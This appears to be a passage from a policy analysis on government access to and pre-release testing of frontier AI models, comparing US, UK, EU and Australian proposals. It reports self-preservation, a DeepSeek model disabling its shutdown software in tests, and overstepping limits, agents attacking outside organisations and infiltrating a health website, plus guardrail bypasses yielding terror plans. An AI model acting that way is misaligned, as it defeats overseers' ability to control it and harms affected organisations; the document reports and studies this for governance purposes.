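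FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports the companies' objections. Anthropic, whose objections were the most substantial, argued that the products could not be compared because they were tested on different scenarios. It also pointed out that GAO had not measured what the investigators could have done without AI, so the test could not show uplift. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, a fair question because the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. Google said its models had improved since the tests, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that the paid American accounts GAO used were a lower risk than free or foreign ones.

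GAO tested each product once, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5 to 100 per cent, though it disproves any claim that the guardrails always work. The missing baseline is the more serious flaw, because Congress needs to know how much the chatbots add to the danger.

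### What testers gain and lose without permission

GAO's investigators chose the products, the questions and the dates, and could embarrass the developers without risking future access. The developers could not prepare for the test or give the investigators a special version. A foreign audit office could do much the same wherever these products are sold.

The investigators had only a customer's access, so they could not see the models' raw reasoning or switch off their filters. Testing a closed product this way is more like studying a satellite picture of a nuclear site than carrying out an IAEA inspection. A tester who has downloaded a model's open weights, however, has deeper access than UK AISI is publicly known to have had to any unreleased American model.

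Neither approach works before release. By the time GAO published, all four companies said their products had improved. OpenAI had tried the relevant prompts on GPT-6 Astra, which refused them. The delay is more serious for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is out. No uninvited tester can examine a model that a developer uses only internally, such as GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI shelved its release.

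### What Washington and Beijing can see

Beijing can learn a lot about American models' capabilities from UK AISI's reports. Even the American reports on Chinese models are useful, since the one on GLM-5.2 gives scores for three American models with their outer filters disabled. On the Chrome tasks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies, so Chinese testers could not easily have measured this themselves. The Kimi K3 results two weeks later did not name the leading American models. None of these reports shows what American developers have in training or what the US centre finds in classified tests.

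The US government can learn a lot about Chinese models because so many are open, but it learns less about closed ones. Before the weights of Kimi K3 came out, for example, the institutes could run only a limited set of tests. For a model that stays closed, American testers would depend on whatever service the developer offers the public, what it publishes and intelligence gathering.

Chinese developers publish little about safety. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the research company SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies up to September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the releases, and only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis stressed that the figures measure disclosure and do not prove that the companies failed to test.

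Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, provided some independent evidence when it ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model in October 2026. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When told to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the software in 2 per cent. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a critical report as American propaganda when a Chinese group wrote it about a Chinese model. The report also gives Washington evidence from testers with no obvious reason to make DeepSeek look bad.

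No Chinese developer is publicly known to give a foreign institute early access to a model. American developers are also unlikely to give Chinese testers early access, especially since the House committee claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

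On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent warned against illusions about their differences and said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

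This resembles the British agreement with Australia more than the one with the United States, because it covers methods and warnings but not access to models. It could still help. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese company, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Shared methods could also help each side interpret the other's published results. But China would learn of an incident only if the United States detected it and chose to report it, and neither side could check that the other was reporting everything.

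### Britain's offer to the G20

Britain wants a broader agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street sets out four principles for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
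- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that dangerous uses stay out of the wrong hands.

If other countries take up Burnham's offer of UK AISI's expertise, AISI staff could teach a new institute how to build a simulated network, choose a token limit and spot cheating. The institute could then test any released model without waiting for the developer's permission. This would be especially valuable to countries that can't afford to develop such tests. But Britain can't promise those countries access to unreleased models.

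Members of the compact could go further by agreeing to let foreign experts examine models before release. The third principle does not specify who would choose the experts, which models they could see or whether a developer could refuse them access.

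## Proposals to make access a legal duty

In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers in Washington, London and Canberra proposed laws that would require developers to submit their models for testing. The European Union already has such a law. The proposals differ in what triggers a test, what testers may see, how long they have, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens if a developer refuses.

Most existing rules for frontier developers require much less than access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states and foreign governments that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it manages risk, and publishing one doesn't let anyone else examine the model.

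### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409 that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This scope is broader than that of the order, which concentrates on hacking, but MeriTalk's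 summary does not mention loss of control.

The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take up to 30 more. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it without a completed review.

The bill's strength therefore depends on how many reviews the NSA can finish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a related framework, in which the US centre must test models before release but cannot block them. It likewise argues that such a requirement is only as binding as the tester's capacity allows.

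If five developers each submitted four models a year, there would be 20 models to review. A team that needs the full 60 days for each review can finish about six a year. Two teams would finish 12, and the other eight models could go on sale without a completed review. Four teams could review all 20, but only if the submissions were spread out over the year.

If the IAEA can't verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, its Board can report this to the Security Council. Under the American bill, by contrast, the developer can release its model if the review isn't finished in time. A company could therefore benefit from answering the NSA's questions slowly, unless the rules paused the deadline while the NSA waited for answers.

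Much depends on regulations that the Commerce Department would write with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would get "full access". That could mean access to the model's weights, or only a login to use the model with its filters off. Neither outlet mentions a penalty for refusing. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

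Other American bills separate the powers that Gottheimer would combine. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. This would help in an emergency, but officials would still need a way to learn that a model was dangerous.

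Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring. Gottheimer doubts that private testers can replace government reviews, because the testers lack capacity and security clearances. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

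### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it cannot tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

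The Commission can demand access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. Each demand must give reasons and set a deadline. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

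The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has used Article 92 on any model.

The power is much closer to the special inspection that the IAEA requested in North Korea than to a routine test, because it starts from a doubt about a particular case. It does not make developers wait for approval before they launch. Because the Act's duties mostly concern models on the European market, the power is also poorly suited to examining a model that a company uses only internally or sells only to Americans.

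### What British lawmakers want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law applies to AI mainly after it is deployed, which puts the responsibility on users instead of designers. The committee found that regulators can neither test a system before release nor block its release. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI has no power to fill this gap.

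This worried some members of the House of Lords in June. One told a minister that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including flaws that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the product "regardless" (Hansard). The speaker wanted UK AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The speaker did not say how much Anthropic had fixed by then, which a regulator with access could have checked.

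On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a full legal regime in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence showed that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

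The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change to a system's abilities, guardrails or use would trigger a new assessment.

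The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services. It could also pause high-risk training and testing, which would let it intervene long before the NSA could under the American bill. The power to intervene during testing matters because the agents that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. "Meaningful access" still needs a definition, since developers and testers would probably disagree about whether it includes the model's weights.

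The government has been reluctant to commit to legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. He said UK AISI already received pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Within two months, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that in November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help.

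Ministers had gone further while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. They agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful developers. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but the stated aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". Parliament could have put UK AISI on a statutory footing, making it harder for a later government to abolish, without giving it a right to test any models.

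### Australia's plan

Australia has no leading frontier developer, but an OpenAI agent infiltrated one of its government health websites. On 10 November, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the models covered.

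A parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An American developer might then comply in Australia with a test done in Britain or the United States. This would save much duplicated work, but Australia would be relying on testers whose access to the models it could not guarantee.

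| | What triggers a test? | What can testers see? | Time limit | Can it stop a release? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | A first release or a substantial modification | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | 30 days, with up to 30 more | Generally, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, but not if the government misses its deadline | None reported |
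| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | The model, through its interface or other means, including source code | Set in each demand | It does not hold up a launch, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Commons committee | A designated high-risk system, or a material change to one | "Meaningful access" for independent evaluators | For the bill to settle | Yes, and it could pause training too | For the bill to settle |
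| Australian government | A frontier company operating in Australia | Independent evaluation, with details undecided | Undecided | No such power announced | "Significant", amount undecided |

### The case for staying voluntary

A developer that trusts its testers may show them more than any law would require. OpenAI, for example, let UK AISI read the reasoning of the monitor protecting its models. If access were a legal duty, a company might send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only the minimum.

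This is the best argument for the voluntary system, but it applies mainly to a badly designed law. A law can set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more, just as regulated nuclear plants still invite OSART teams. The Australian committee also suggests that regulators should not be able to impose penalties based on the information that companies have to report about potential unauthorised activity, though they could investigate independently. A similar rule for test findings would make it less risky for developers to be candid. Developers already have reasons to be guarded under the voluntary system, as the June restrictions on Anthropic showed.

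LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks developers need legislation for their own protection. It argues that officials have been relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, and that affected companies get no due process. A statute could give companies written reasons, a deadline and an appeal.

Developers have asked for compulsory rules, which weakens the argument that such rules would end their cooperation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). Its proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment in September. However, obeying a law a week before a launch is harder than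 supporting it in general. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* also notes that rich companies have a self-interest in such rules, because they can absorb the cost of testing more easily than smaller rivals.

Speed is a harder problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, so a full 60-day review of the second would have taken up most of the time between them. The developer could submit the model earlier, but the NSA might then test a different version from the one on sale. Legislation also becomes outdated quickly when the tests change every few months. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law that lets officials update thresholds, access and measurement methods. That would help with outdated tests, but any useful review will still delay some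 launches.

Supporters of the voluntary system also fear losing experts. UK AISI competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and a researcher who joined to study new models might not want to spend months preparing evidence for a court. There is little evidence about how many would leave. The US centre has no compulsory powers and still lost two directors in 2026, so voluntary status does not guarantee stability. If a separate regulator did the enforcement, UK AISI's researchers could mostly continue their current work.

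The limited reach of British law is a harder objection to answer. Britain can fine a company that sells there, or bar its product, but it can't seize weights from a computer in Virginia. A duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. If the US government used export controls to forbid sharing a model that Britain required the developer to share, the developer would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

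A British law would work best on products that companies want to sell in Britain, and on Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Its reach would grow if other countries adopted the same terms, because a company might give up its British customers but would be very unlikely to give up its European and Australian customers as well. Access to models that never leave the United States would require American law or American consent.

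### Why some want the tester kept separate from the regulator

The Tony Blair Institute wants UK AISI to become an independent technical body and argues that making it a regulator would threaten the trust it depends on. An engineer who tells a tester about a half-understood flaw might get help with it, but if the tester can also ban the product, the engineer's employer may prefer that the engineer not mention the flaw. Such a tester may also have to defend its findings in court, which gives it an awkward stake in them.

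ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make UK AISI the regulator. This has practical advantages. Britain has few people who can test a frontier model, so a separate regulator might have to hire them away from UK AISI or accept its conclusions without checking them. Passing findings between organisations also takes time, which is a serious drawback if a model is due for release within days.

The Commons committee's division of labour seems better for Britain, where UK AISI already exists and its access still depends on developers' goodwill. But keeping the two bodies separate protects developers' candour only if the rules specify what UK AISI must pass on to the regulator. Developers would treat the two as one body if the regulator automatically received every conversation, but a regulator that received only what developers agreed to share would depend on them almost as much as UK AISI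 does now.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier companies give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to New Jersey 101.5, Anthropic planned to give its evaluators desks, entry badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to having embedded evaluators too.

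This could solve a problem that most of the bills don't address. An institute that gets a model for a few days before launch can't see how the company behaved during the previous six months. Someone who works in the building can watch the company train and use a model, notice a skipped check, and ask the person who skipped it why. The role resembles that of an OSART team at a nuclear plant, except that an OSART team leaves after two and a half weeks.

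The company grants the evaluators' access and can withdraw it, so the value of the arrangement depends on who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and whether they can tell anyone if the company shuts them out of a meeting. Evaluators who spend every day with the staff may also come to see things as the staff do. The Australian committee envisages evaluators with the same "employee-like access" as part of its legal framework, which would address the risk of a company withdrawing access but not the risk of evaluators adopting the staff's views.

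On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

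The accord at least sets common expectations for several competitors, which a single company's pledge can't do. A board committee might also give an uncomfortable finding to directors who can delay a launch. But the accord's reported terms concern how the companies police themselves and don't give government testers a right to see a model. Embedded evaluators would probably learn more, provided the companies let them report what they find.

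### A duty to whom?

If Congress passed Gottheimer's bill, OpenAI could no longer decide whether the NSA saw its next model. Chinese officials still could not send an inspector, keep a record of the test or vote on what to do about the result. The review might even alarm them, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and would get early access to the American models that are best at hacking.

The same limit applies in the nuclear industry. Britain's nuclear regulator can reassure foreign governments that British power plants are well run, but it can't reassure them that Britain isn't making plutonium for weapons, because the regulator answers to the British state.

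Article 92 goes a little further than the American bill, because it lets officials from outside the United States demand access to an American model. The developer has a reason to comply if it wants to enter those officials' market. China could pass the same law, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in mainland China, so they would have little reason to comply.

| Proposal | What it would share with nuclear safeguards | What a rival state would still lack |
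|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | A legal duty to admit examiners | Any part in the test, and any right to the result |
| Commons committee | A duty of access, and a body that must act on findings | The same, and British law can't reach models kept in the United States |
| Article 92 | Examiners from outside the developer's home country, who can demand access when in doubt | A role in choosing the examiners or judging their findings |
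| Australian government | Compulsory evaluation, perhaps relying on partner institutes | A place among those partners |
| Embedded evaluators | A continuing presence on site | Evaluators who don't need the company's permission to stay |
| White House accord | A check by outsiders | A legal duty, and access for any government |

None of the proposals includes the seals and independently held samples that let the IAEA check later whether something has changed. A national law could include a version of these, for example by requiring developers to give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each tested model, but a rival country would still have to trust that regulator.

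National laws could nevertheless help make an international system possible. Nuclear safeguards build on the accounts of nuclear material that each state has to keep under INFCIRC/153. A state without legal authority over its nuclear companies could hardly promise the IAEA access to their plants. For the same reason, the United States can't reliably promise another country access to OpenAI's models while OpenAI remains free to refuse the US government.

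The Commons committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on model access and safety assessments, and to assess the options for a treaty (SCL). It says that seeking an international agreement must not delay protections at home. Acting without waiting for a treaty makes sense, because a law about British testers needs only Parliament's approval, while a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI would need the consent of the US and Chinese governments.
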